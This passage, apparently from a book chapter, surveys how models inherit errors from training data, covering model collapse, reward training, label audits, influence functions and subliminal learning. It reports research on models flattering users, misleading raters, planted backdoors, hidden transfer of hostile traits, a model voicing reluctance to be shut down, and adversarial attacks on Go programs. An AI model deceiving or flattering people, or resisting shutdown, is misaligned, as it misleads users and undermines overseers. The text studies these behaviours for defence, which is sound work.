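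AlphaGo Master, another version, started from human games and then improved by self-play. A larger AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, beat it by 89 games to 11. The early human examples may have done lasting harm, but Master also used hand-made features and a somewhat different way of evaluating positions, so we can't tell from the match whether the human examples contributed to its loss. Any such harm didn't stop Master from beating top professionals 60–0 online.

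### What self-play fails to find

A program that plays only itself sees only the positions that its own play produces. Tesauro warned in 1995 that in games without dice, such a program might explore a narrow range of positions and settle on a terrible strategy that seems to work because its opponent has the same weakness. Researchers had already seen this in checkers and Go. In backgammon, the dice helped TD-Gammon by forcing it into varied positions. Go has no dice, so AlphaGo Zero added noise to its search and varied its choices in the first 30 moves of each training game.

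Programs of this type still had weaknesses. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues attacked KataGo, a leading open Go program that had learned mainly from self-play. They trained a second program solely to beat KataGo, and it won more than 97% of their games with KataGo at a superhuman setting. The attacker loses to human amateurs, but it beats KataGo by steering the game towards positions with large encircling groups of stones, which KataGo badly misjudges. A strong human player learned the method and used it without a computer's help, and it also worked against other top programs.

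This weakness can't have been copied from people, who seldom misjudge such positions so badly. It resembles the case of four chess players who share a favourite mistake. When both sides of a training game misjudge a position in the same way, neither exploits the error, so the result gives no information about it.

KataGo's developers tried to fix the weakness by adding such positions to the training. Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested that defence and two others in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024): training the program repeatedly against new attackers, and changing the design of the network. Some defences stopped the known attack, but newly trained attackers beat every defence, mostly with variations on the same idea. The programs had learned to handle particular examples of the weakness without learning the general principle.

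A typical opponent never creates these positions, so the problem does not show up in average playing strength. The problem matters more where someone has a reason to look for the weakness.

### Why a model's own text is different

Self-play improves a program by training it on its own output, but training a language model on its own text can make it worse. Self-play works because a game has a result. If a bad move loses the game, training makes the program less likely to repeat it. Generated text has no comparable signal to mark a sentence as false.

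Suppose a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and the same wrong answer the other 60%. It writes many answers, a new model learns from them, and the process repeats. The first two columns below show what happens if nobody checks the answers. In the third column, the answers are moves in a game. The right move wins 55% of the time and the wrong one 45%, and each new model learns only from the winners' moves.

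| Round of training | Unchecked, temperature 1 | Unchecked, temperature 0.5 | Winners' moves only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| 1 | 40% | 31% | 45% |
| 2 | 40% | 16% | 50% |
| 3 | 40% | 4% | 55% |

Without a check, the model at best stays the same, and at a low temperature, a mistake it makes most of the time becomes one it makes nearly every time. The game result is a weak check here, since the wrong move still wins 45% of the time, but using it raises the right move's share every round, to 83% after ten.

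The first column assumes unlimited text. With a limited sample, rare things can disappear by chance. Suppose 1% of a model's documents mention an unusual fact, and its successor learns from 100 of them. The chance that none of the 100 mentions the fact is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. If none does, a successor that copies the frequencies in its data will never mention the fact, and neither will any later model. The chance that the fact has vanished is 53% after two rounds and more than 80% after ten.

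Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) call this process model collapse in *AI Models Collapse When Trained on Recursively Generated Data*. First the rare parts of the data disappear, and later the output loses most of its variety. They trained a small language model, OPT-125m, on Wikipedia text, then trained each later model on a replacement for that text generated by the model before it. Later models predicted genuine Wikipedia text less well. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of various colours.

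Rare mistakes are as likely to disappear by chance as rare facts, so model collapse isn't simply a build-up of errors. But when a misconception is common and its correction is rare, the correction is much more likely to disappear than the misconception.

The experiment threw away most or all of the original text after the first round, which developers have no reason to do. When Shumailov and colleagues kept a random 10% of it, the damage was much smaller. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues studied what happens if each generation's text is added to the original data without replacing any of it. They proved a result for linear regression, a simple statistical model. If one round of fitting produces an average error E, then after n rounds

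- with replacement, the error is n × E;
- with accumulation, it is at most (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²) × E, which never exceeds about 1.64E.

After ten rounds, the error is therefore 10E in one case and at most 1.55E in the other. Their experiments with small language models and with image and molecule generators showed the same contrast.

This reply is convincing about runaway collapse, but errors that stay bounded can still make a model worse. Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Model Collapse*, analysed training on a fixed mixture of real and lower-quality synthetic data. In their setting, even one synthetic example in a thousand could eventually stop a model from improving as its training set grew. Both results can be true, because Gerstgrasser and colleagues ask whether the error grows without limit over many generations, and Dohmatob and colleagues ask whether more data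 keeps reducing it. Keeping the original text in the training data also preserves any mistakes its human authors made.

In *Beyond Model Collapse* (2025), Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues had models generate solutions to a mathematical task and summaries of news articles, then trained new models only on the outputs that a verifier had selected. This prevented the collapse they saw with unselected outputs, even when the verifier was imperfect. Developers do something similar when they train models on problems whose answers can be checked, such as proofs or programs that must pass tests. The model can then learn from its own attempts, much as AlphaGo Zero did. But if the tests miss a certain bug, training rewards programs that contain it as much as programs that don't.

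### When people supply the score

Most questions that people ask a chatbot have no winner and no test suite. Developers therefore often ask human raters which of two answers is better, and train a reward model to predict their choices. It gives each answer a score r, and the usual formula for the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is

P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Tesauro trained Neurogammon in a similar way, by having it score two options separately and learn from a person's choice between them. The reward model imitates the raters, so it learns their systematic errors for the same reason a chess model learns a player's habitual blunders. If it predicted the ratings perfectly, it would have learned all of those errors.

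The next stage can amplify these errors. Developers train the language model to produce answers that score well, with a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour. In a common version, the optimal model gives each answer a probability proportional to its original probability times e^(r/β), where r is the answer's score and β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose raters choose a pleasing false answer over a disappointing true one 60% of the time. The difference in score is then ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. If the original model gave both answers equally often and β is 0.1, the optimal model will give the false one 98% of the time.

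If raters choose the true answer 60% of the time, the same arithmetic favours the truth. Like sampling at a low temperature, this kind of training turns a modest majority among raters into near unanimity in the model's answers. It can therefore remove many common misconceptions, which most careful raters recognise, but it can also reinforce the mistakes that most raters share.

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues looked for one such error, sycophancy. A sycophantic assistant tells users what they want to hear, for example by agreeing with a mistaken opinion. All five assistants they tested did this. The researchers then analysed about 15,000 human comparisons from a public dataset and found that agreement with the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer people preferred.

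They also tested the reward model behind Claude 2, an assistant from Anthropic, on common misconceptions. It scored a well-written answer that endorsed the user's mistake above a brief correction 95% of the time. Corrections that came with a helpful explanation did much better, but on the hardest misconceptions the model still scored the flattering answer higher about 45% of the time. The human raters made the same kind of mistake less often.

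Ratings aren't the only cause of sycophancy. Sharma and colleagues found it in the model before it was trained on ratings, and that training increased some forms but not others. A language model may learn to agree with people from ordinary conversations in its pretraining text.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained models on ratings and then asked people with limited time to judge whether the models' answers were correct. The training made the answers more convincing but not more accurate. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24% on reading questions and by 18% on programming problems. If raters can't spot a certain kind of mistake, training on their judgements rewards answers that contain it.

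In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days of releasing it because the model had become excessively flattering. In *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025), the company explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed this had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Some testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the standard tests looked good and the company released the update.

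More ratings from ordinary users may not help. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) had people discuss personal conflicts with either a flattering model or a more critical one. Those who used the flattering model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make up with the other person, yet they rated its answers higher. This error is systematic, so collecting more ratings would measure it more precisely without removing it.

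### Strong students and weak teachers

The outlook would be better if a capable model could learn what its raters meant and ignore their mistakes. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI tested this with a small model in the place of the human. They trained the small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and trained a much larger model on those imperfect labels. They measured how much of the gap the large model closed:

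recovered share = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

The ceiling is the large model's accuracy after training on correct labels. With a supervisor at 60%, a student at 75% and a ceiling of 90%, the student has recovered half the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling.

On a set of language tasks, GPT-4 recovered about half the gap when its labels came from a model around the level of GPT-2. Results were worse on chess puzzles, where students of the weakest supervisors recovered almost nothing. Students recovered only about a tenth of the gap when predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, the task that matters most for training on ratings.

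The students did copy some of their supervisors' mistakes. Burns and colleagues found that students often agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right, so some of that agreement must have been on wrong answers. Suppose a supervisor labels 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 70 right. A perfect student would agree with it on only those 70. A student that agrees with 65 of the right labels and 15 of the 30 wrong ones agrees on 80 in total. It has copied half the supervisor's mistakes, though it still scores 80% because it disagrees with the other 15 wrong labels.

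Larger students copied fewer mistakes than smaller ones, although they had more capacity to memorise them. Changing the loss to reward students for confidence in their own answers reduced the copying further and raised the recovered share on the language tasks to almost 80%. This probably works because the large model has already learned much of what it needs to answer correctly during pretraining, and the labels mainly specify the task. The supervisor's errors had more influence where pretraining was less useful, as with chess puzzles.

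Burns and colleagues point out that a large model may find it harder to avoid copying human errors than a small model's errors. A small model's mistakes are peculiar to it, so a large model may find them hard to predict and give the correct answer instead. Pretraining text is full of human mistakes, so a large model can predict them very well. In Krestnikov's experiments with false mathematical rules, models likewise favoured the right answer only when they couldn't predict the errors.

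Replacing human raters with models doesn't avoid the problem either. *Great Models Think Alike and This Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) compared which questions different models got wrong. Models trained on a weaker model's labels improved more when the two made different mistakes. But the mistakes of more capable models overlapped more, and models acting as judges gave higher scores to models similar to themselves. Adding more such judges to a panel would therefore do little to correct the mistakes they share.

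## Auditing a dataset for flaws a model would inherit

An audit looks for mistakes in a dataset before a model learns them. One of the most thorough audits covers RVL-CDIP, a collection of 400,000 scanned pages. Researchers use it to train and test programs that sort documents. The pages come from US tobacco company files that litigation made public, and each has one of 16 labels, such as letter, memo or invoice. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (Larson and Leach, 2026) describes how seven student volunteers checked every label over about two years.

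### Choosing a standard

The dataset's creators had never published definitions of the 16 types, so Larson and Leach wrote their own for the volunteers to judge the labels by. A letter, for example, usually has a letterhead and opens with "Dear", while a memo often has "To", "From" and "Subject" headings. They revised the criteria whenever a borderline case exposed a gap, and the project lead rechecked every label that a volunteer rejected or doubted. On a sample of 1,500 pages, the volunteers' agreement was 0.74, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

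Larson and Leach based this standard partly on the existing labels. Where those labels consistently treated a borderline type of document one way, the standard does the same, so a handwritten letter counts as "handwritten" and not as "letter". That is sensible for a sorting task, but a standard taken from the labels can't expose a mistake that nearly all of them share. An audit of medical text or code needs a standard from elsewhere, such as clinical evidence or a test suite.

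About 10.5% of the labels were wrong. For roughly half of the mislabeled pages, none of the 16 labels fitted. The error rate ranged from 1.5% for résumés to 31% for letters.

An error rate alone doesn't show which errors a model will inherit. Krestnikov's 86-million-parameter models partly resisted random errors but not the main coherent false rules, so an auditor also has to measure whether the errors follow the same pattern. Many of them do in RVL-CDIP. Volunteers relabelled 3,878 "letters", 84% of them as memos. They ‌also relabelled some invoices, 87% of them as budgets, and some scientific publications, 92% of them as news articles. If the errors had been spread evenly over the other 15 document types, each type would have received about 7%.

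A model may not inherit errors even when they have a clear direction. At most about 12% of memos were labelled "letter", so a model that learned the usual label for memos would still classify the mislabelled ones correctly. It would inherit the error only if some recognisable kind of memo, perhaps those on headed paper, mostly carried the wrong label.

For example, the corpus contains 494 pages with the phrase "image not available", and 375 of them, about three quarters, are wrongly labeled "advertisement". Larson and Leach trained 45 classifiers on the original labels. Every classifier classified all 54 pages with this phrase in the test set as advertisements, including 11 that had other labels.

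### What a random sample misses

At the volunteers' pace, the same team would need 5,000 years to read a billion documents. Auditors of large datasets therefore have to sample.

A random sample estimates an overall error rate well. In 2023, Larson and Leach's team checked 16,000 of the training pages and estimated the error rate at 9.8%. The full review later found 10.45% for the same part of the corpus. But the sample didn't reveal some patterns. The volunteers noticed only after reading whole categories that press releases appeared under both "news article" and "presentation", and more often under "presentation".

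Rare flaws are a bigger problem. If a share p of the documents has a flaw, the chance that n random documents contain none is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If about 0.03% of the documents in a dataset are flawed, a random sample of 10,000 has a 5% chance of containing none of them. A sample of that size with no flawed documents therefore rules out, at 95% confidence, only flaws more common than 0.03%. In a dataset of a billion documents, about 300,000 could still be flawed.

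In an earlier experiment, 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor. If 250 documents in a dataset of one billion had a flaw, an auditor reading documents at random would find one in every four million on average, and would have to read about 12 million for a 95% chance of finding at least one.

Sampling works much better within a subject. In the earlier example of an obscure medicine, 250 of the 350 documents about it made the same false claim. An auditor who read five of the 350 at random would miss the claim about once in 500 attempts. But the auditor has to know which medicine to check, so a list of subjects on which errors would do the most harm is probably a better starting point than a larger random sample.

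### Confident learning

Auditors can also have a model pick out suspicious labels for people to check. Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, set out a popular way to do this:

1. Split the data into parts, usually four. Train a model on three parts and have it predict the labels of the fourth, and repeat until every example has a prediction from a model that didn't train on it.
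2. For each label, average the probability that the models gave it over all the examples that carry it. This average is the label's threshold.
3. Count an example as really belonging to a class if the probability of that class reaches the threshold. If several classes qualify, take the most probable.
4. Flag the examples whose given label differs from the class they count towards.

The table applies this to six invented pages.

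| Page | Given label | Probability of letter | Probability of memo | Counts as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Letter | 0.9 | 0.1 | Letter |
| B | Letter | 0.8 | 0.2 | Letter |
| C | Letter | 0.1 | 0.9 | Memo (flagged) |
| D | Memo | 0.1 | 0.9 | Memo |
| E | Memo | 0.2 | 0.8 | Memo |
| F | Memo | 0.3 | 0.7 | Neither |

The threshold for letters is 0.6, the average of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, and the threshold for memos is 0.8. Page C has a "letter" label but passes the memo threshold, so the method flags it. Page F passes neither threshold, so the method leaves it out of the counts. The method then scales the counts to the number of pages with each label. Here it would estimate that one of the three "letter" labels and none of the three "memo" labels are wrong.

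A separate threshold for each class helps when a model is more confident about some classes than others. If the model gives nearly every page a high probability of being a letter, the threshold for letters rises too.

*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) applied the method to ten popular test sets of images, text and sound. Five paid workers reviewed each flagged example, and a label counted as wrong if fewer than three agreed with it. By this standard, 51% of the flagged labels were wrong on average. These confirmed errors made up at least 3.3% of all labels on average, ranging from 0.15% for handwritten digits to 10% for QuickDraw, a collection of sketches.

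These figures are lower bounds because nobody had checked the unflagged examples. When experts reviewed a sample of ImageNet's images, they rejected 41% of the flagged labels and 16% of the unflagged ones. Since the method left 89% of images unflagged, Northcutt and colleagues estimate that it missed errors on about 14% of all images, and that the true error rate is near 20%, not 6%. More than half of the missed errors were on images that fit two labels, so they are less serious than the total suggests.

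The study also found some evidence that better models inherit more errors. The researchers scored 34 models on the ImageNet pictures that had a wrong label and an agreed correction. NASNet, a large model, ranked first by the original labels but 29th by the corrected ones, while ResNet-18, a small model, rose from last to first.

I think part of this reversal comes from how the researchers chose the pictures. They used the predictions of another model, ResNet-50, to find the errors, and each agreed correction was the label it had predicted. Models that resemble ResNet-50 should therefore do well on the corrected labels, and ResNet-50 itself came second. A fairer comparison would use errors that people found without a model's help.

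### Errors the checking model has learned

Confident learning relies on disagreement between a label and a model's prediction, so it fails when the model has learned the error. Suppose 80 of 100 memos on headed paper are labelled "letter". A model trained on similar pages will give each memo a probability of about 0.8 of being a letter and 0.2 of being a memo. The method can flag the 80 wrong labels only if the memo threshold is 0.2 or less, but that threshold is the average memo probability across all pages labelled as memos and will be much higher. If the letter threshold is 0.8 or less, the method flags the 20 correct labels instead.

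The proofs for confident learning assume that the chance of a wrong label depends only on an example's true class. Under that assumption, every memo is equally likely to be mislabelled "letter", and the model learns what a memo looks like from the clear majority that are labelled correctly. Errors concentrated on one kind of memo break the assumption, even if they are a small share of all memos, so the proofs don't cover them.

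Larson and Leach give this as their reason for using people. Their results also give a rough estimate of how often a model agrees with a bad label. A simple classifier that used each page's text and image matched 93.1% of all 40,000 original test labels and 96.8% of the 35,280 labels that the volunteers had confirmed. So it must have matched about 65% of the remaining labels, which were wrong or doubtful. A check that looks for disagreement between model and label would find few of the errors in that 65%.

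Duplicate pages make this worse. About 35% of the test pages had a duplicate or near-duplicate in the training set, as did 48% of the test pages that the volunteers relabelled. If two copies of a page carry the same wrong label and fall into different parts of the data, a model can learn the error from one copy and be scored as correct for repeating it on the other. Auditors should therefore find the copies first and keep them in the same part.

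*Adaptive Label Error Detection* (2026) reports that confident learning also misses many wrong labels on medical images, particularly when those labels have already made the classifier worse, though it raises few false alarms.

*Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer method that can find some errors a model has fully learned. The method uses an example's gradient, the list of parameter changes that would lower the loss on that example. Once the model has learned a wrong label, the gradient becomes very small, but its pattern across the parameters remains. If a picture of a cat is labeled "dog", the pattern combines the features of a cat with the error signal for a dog, so it does not match the typical pattern for either class. The method then tries the closest other label and flags the example if its pattern fits that class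 better.

Li and colleagues tested this on small photographs that people had labelled carelessly, with 40% of the labels wrong. One model trained for so long that its predictions disagreed with only 1% of the wrong labels. The new method still flagged 72% of the wrong labels, and 97% of its flags were right. But it compares each example with the average pattern of a class, which it computes from the given labels. If most pictures of one breed of dog were labelled "cat", they would probably influence the average pattern for cats, and the method might miss them.

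### Tracing a wrong answer to its data

An auditor can also start with a mistake a model makes and look for its cause in the data. Suppose a language model gives the wrong founding date for a town. The auditor can trace the date in three main ways.

| Method | What it computes | Main cost | What it can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text search | Which documents contain the model's words | An index of the training data | That the claim was in the data |
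| Influence functions | The estimated effect of giving a document slightly more weight | A gradient for every document considered | Which documents probably mattered |
| Retraining | The answers of a model that never saw the suspect documents | One or more training runs | Whether those documents caused the error |

Text search needs the fewest resources of these methods. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a search tool for the OLMo models, whose developers publish the training data. The tool finds every stretch of an answer that appears word for word in the training text, which is several trillion tokens long. It then keeps the longest and most distinctive matches and shows documents that contain them. The whole process usually takes a few seconds.

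A match shows only that the model could have learned the date from that document. Liu and colleagues warn users not to interpret the results as causes. Searching for exact words also misses pages that give the same date in a differently worded sentence. The exposure test that Al-Kaswan and colleagues used for bugs has similar limits, and it doesn't return the matching documents.

Influence functions try to estimate causes. They ask how the model's answer would change if one training document counted slightly more. For a document z and a model with parameters θ, the estimate is

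influence = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

Here ∇L(z, θ) is the gradient of the loss on the document, and the document pushes the parameters in the opposite direction. The matrix H describes how strongly the rest of the training data resists a push in each direction. The first factor, ∇f(θ), measures how the log-probability of the answer changes with the parameters. A positive result means the document made the answer more likely.

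H has a row and a column for every parameter, so nobody can compute it exactly for a large model. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, approximated it for models with up to 52 billion parameters. They could search only a selection of the training text, because each document needs its own gradient.

For small models, the most influential passages often just shared words with the question, while for the largest they were more often related to it in meaning. For example, the passages that most influenced a model's response about not wanting to be shut down included stories about machines that wanted to survive, a connection that an exact-word search could not have found.

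Text search and influence functions can also select different training passages for the same fact. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) traced facts that an eight-billion-parameter model had learned back to its training data. Ordinary text search was better at finding passages that stated the fact, but a little further training on the passages found through influence functions raised the probability of the right answer more. A document can therefore state a claim without being the main reason the model repeats it.

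Influence functions handle shared errors poorly because they estimate the effect of one small change at a time. With 250 false documents and 100 correct ones about the medicine, a model that copies these frequencies repeats the false claim 71% of the time. Removing one false document lowers this by only 0.08 percentage points, so no single document looks important. Multiplying that effect by 250 predicts a fall to 51%, but removing all 250 documents would lower the rate to zero. An auditor should group documents that make the same claim before estimating their effect.

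The scores can also become less reliable as training goes on. Li and colleagues compared several methods, including self-influence, which measures how strongly an example affects the model's loss on that same example. Wrong labels stand out at first because they are hard to learn. After the models had learned nearly all of them, self-influence ranked a wrong label above a right one only 73–76% of the time on the most carelessly labelled photographs, compared with 50% for guessing. TracIn, which adds up such scores over several saved stages of training, did better, but few developers release those stages.

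Retraining without the suspect documents gives the most direct evidence. Two training runs on identical data can differ by chance, so a careful test needs several runs. It also needs a control that removes the same number of documents at random, since shrinking the dataset can itself change the model.

Li and colleagues retrained image classifiers without the flagged examples in 22 settings with wrong labels, and accuracy rose every time, by 11.6 percentage points on average. As a control, they removed the same number of random examples, which changed accuracy by less than two points. This is good evidence that the flagged examples were causing errors. Retraining a large language model once takes as much compute as the original training run, so researchers usually have to test a smaller model and hope that the result carries over.

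All three methods need the training data. He and colleagues point out that when developers don't disclose where their data came from, nobody else can reliably trace an output to its source.

### Traits that reading cannot reveal

Some data can change a model even though every example in it looks harmless. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) call this subliminal learning. They told a language model, GPT-4.1 nano, that it loved owls, and had it continue lists of numbers. They kept only the answers that consisted entirely of numbers in the required format, then trained a fresh copy of the same model on 10,000 of them. Asked for its favourite animal, this copy chose the owl more than 60% of the time, up from 12% before training. Numbers from a model that hadn't been told it loved owls had no such effect.

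Harmful traits passed on in the same way. Cloud and colleagues took a model that had become hostile after training on insecure code and had it write number lists. They also removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. A model trained on the remaining lists gave harmful or hostile answers to nearly 10% of open-ended questions, compared with less than 1% for control models.

The effect depended on how closely the models were related. Numbers from GPT-4.1 nano didn't pass the trait to Qwen2.5, a model from another company, and numbers from Qwen2.5 had little effect on GPT-4.1 nano. Traits did pass between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which apparently started training from the same parameters. This suggests the lists didn't contain a hidden message about owls, since an unrelated model should have been able to learn that too. Showing a model the lists in a prompt, without training it on them, also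 had no effect.

Cloud and colleagues prove a simple case that explains why the starting point matters. Suppose the model that writes the data, the teacher, starts from parameters θ₀ and training moves it by a small step Δ. On any input, its outputs change by about JΔ, where J records how each output responds to each parameter. The student also starts from θ₀ and takes a small step to bring its outputs closer to the teacher's. Gradient descent on the squared difference moves it in the direction JᵀJΔ. Multiplying this by the teacher's own direction gives

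Δᵀ(JᵀJΔ) = ‖JΔ‖²

A squared length can't be negative, so the student moves either towards the teacher or at a right angle to that direction, whatever the input is about. If the student starts from different parameters, its outputs respond differently, so the result no longer holds.

The proof covers a single small training step by a student that sees the teacher's full outputs. Real students learn from sampled text over many steps, so the proof doesn't predict how strongly they will acquire a trait. It does explain why deleting suspicious numbers may not help, since the trait doesn't depend on any particular number.

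An external standard can't catch this kind of flaw either, because every list is a valid answer to its prompt. The useful evidence is a record of which model wrote the data and what traits that model had. Such records matter more as developers train new models on text from their earlier ones.

### Predicting the effect of training data

Another approach is to check how data would change a model without relying on how the text reads. Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) do this in *Persona Vectors*. A persona vector is a direction in a model's internal activations that corresponds to a trait, such as sycophancy, malice or making things up. They find it as follows:

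1. They describe the trait in words, and another model writes instructions that encourage or discourage it, along with suitable questions.
2. The model under study answers the questions under both kinds of instruction.
3. They average its activations over the answers that show the trait and over those that don't. The difference between the two averages is the persona vector.

To check a dataset, they compare each answer in it with the answer the model would have given by itself:

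score = average of [h(x, y) − h(x, y′)] · v

In this formula, x is the prompt, y the answer in the dataset, y′ the model's own answer, h the average activation over an answer, and v the persona vector scaled to length one. A high score means training on the dataset would shift the model towards the trait.

Chen and colleagues tested this on two open models with seven and eight billion parameters. The scores predicted well which datasets would strengthen a trait. Some of these datasets contained only wrong answers in subjects such as mathematics, with no explicit malice or flattery, yet training on them could strengthen the unwanted traits.

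The method also worked on single examples from a large collection of real chatbot conversations. Models trained on the highest-scoring conversations showed more of the trait than models trained on random ones, even after another language model had removed the conversations that plainly showed it. Conversations that scored high for sycophancy often involved romantic role-play, and those that scored high for making things up often involved answers to vague requests. A reader looking for false statements would probably not have flagged either kind.

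However, the auditor has to name the trait in advance, and the model has to be able to show it when instructed. A false founding date doesn't reflect a persona, so this score is unlikely to find it. The model also has to generate a new answer to every prompt, which takes a lot of compute for a large dataset. A high score is only a prediction, since a well-written story about a villain may score high for malice even if training on it would do no harm.

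Scoring the number lists from the owl experiment this way would test whether persona vectors can find traits that no reader can see. If the lists didn't score high, an auditor would have to train a model on the data and test it.

### Repairs and their side effects

Once auditors have found a flaw, they can delete the bad examples, correct them, change their weight or label their source.

Deleting flagged examples is the simplest option, and a few false alarms may do little harm. When Li and colleagues ran their method on datasets with clean labels and removed whatever it flagged, accuracy changed by at most 0.13 percentage points. Deletion is more dangerous when a check tends to flag labels that disagree with the majority. In the headed-paper memo example, it could remove the 20 correct labels and leave the 80 wrong ones, so that every remaining example would contain the error.

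Removing a whole subject from a dataset has mixed effects. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered text related to biological weapons out of the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models did much worse on questions about the subject and about as well as before on other subjects. But they could still use the information if someone put it in the prompt.

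In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that removing toxic text from training data can make a model's toxicity harder to suppress later. They trained small language models on ordinary web text mixed with different amounts of posts from 4chan, a forum known for abuse. Models trained on more of these posts were more toxic at first, but they also represented toxicity more distinctly, which made it easier to suppress. After suppression, a model trained with a moderate share of the posts was less toxic than one trained only on the ordinary web text.

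The two results are compatible. A model can do without detailed knowledge of weapons, but it has to recognise abuse to avoid it. Common misconceptions are more like abuse in this respect.

Correcting a mislabeled example keeps it in the dataset. Larson and Leach retrained 13 models on their corrected labels and dropped the pages that had no single right label. Measured accuracy rose by 2.7 to 4.5 percentage points, but some of this gain came from fixing the test labels. For example, the accuracy of the classifier that used text and images rose from 93.1% to 94.8% when only the test set changed, and to 97.1% after retraining.

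The corrections helped more on documents from other sources, where one leading model, LayoutLMv3, improved from 81% to 95%. But in all nine comparisons that measured confidence, the retrained models were also more confident about documents that belonged to none of the 16 types, which they should have rejected.

Giving the remaining examples more weight can make up for deleted ones. If only 80% of true letters have the right label and an auditor deletes the rest, letters become too rare in the data. Northcutt and colleagues therefore count each remaining letter 1.25 times (1/0.8). This restores the balance between classes, but it also gives more weight to any errors the audit missed.

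Labelling training text as good or bad lets a model learn from the bad examples without treating them as normal. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) put a "good" or "bad" marker before each piece of training text, based on an automatic score. They then prompted the model with the "good" marker. This greatly reduced unwanted text, such as insults, and largely preserved the model's abilities.

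In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) tried something similar in later training. To each bad example, they added an instruction that openly asked for the bad behaviour. When they tested the model without the instruction, it showed the behaviour much less than a model trained on the same examples alone. The method also reduced the broader hostility that models learn from insecure code and the transfer of traits through number lists. This fits the finding that training on insecure code did little wider damage when the user had asked for insecure code. However, the model still learns the behaviour, so a similar instruction may bring it back.

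### What developers disclose

Good documentation could make many of these checks easier. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) proposes a list of questions for anyone who publishes a dataset. The questions cover who collected the data and how, who labelled it, and whether it contains known errors or duplicates. RVL-CDIP's creators mentioned that the original archive had missing and wrong tags, but nobody could work out how many without definitions of the categories.

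A datasheet can include only what the people filling it in know. People found the letters that were really memos by reading the pages, and a questionnaire filled in at the start would not have listed them.

The European Union requires developers of general-purpose AI models to publish a summary of their training content. Under the European Commission's July 2025 template, they name the main public datasets and state whether they used licensed data or data from their own users. For text collected from the web, they have to list the top 10% of domains by amount of content, with a lower requirement for small companies. They also have to describe how they dealt with copyright and illegal content.

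The summary doesn't list individual documents or show how often a claim appears, and it need not give an error rate. Developers can report the amount of text in broad bands, one of which runs from a billion to ten trillion tokens. A reader may learn that a developer used a certain health website, but not whether the training data included a particular false article, how many copies of it were included, or how much correct text the data contained on the same subject.

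The template is more useful for data generated by other models. It asks developers to name the general-purpose models that produced the data, if those models are on the market. An auditor could use this to check whether a new model was trained on the output of a closely related one, although the name alone would not reveal that model's traits.
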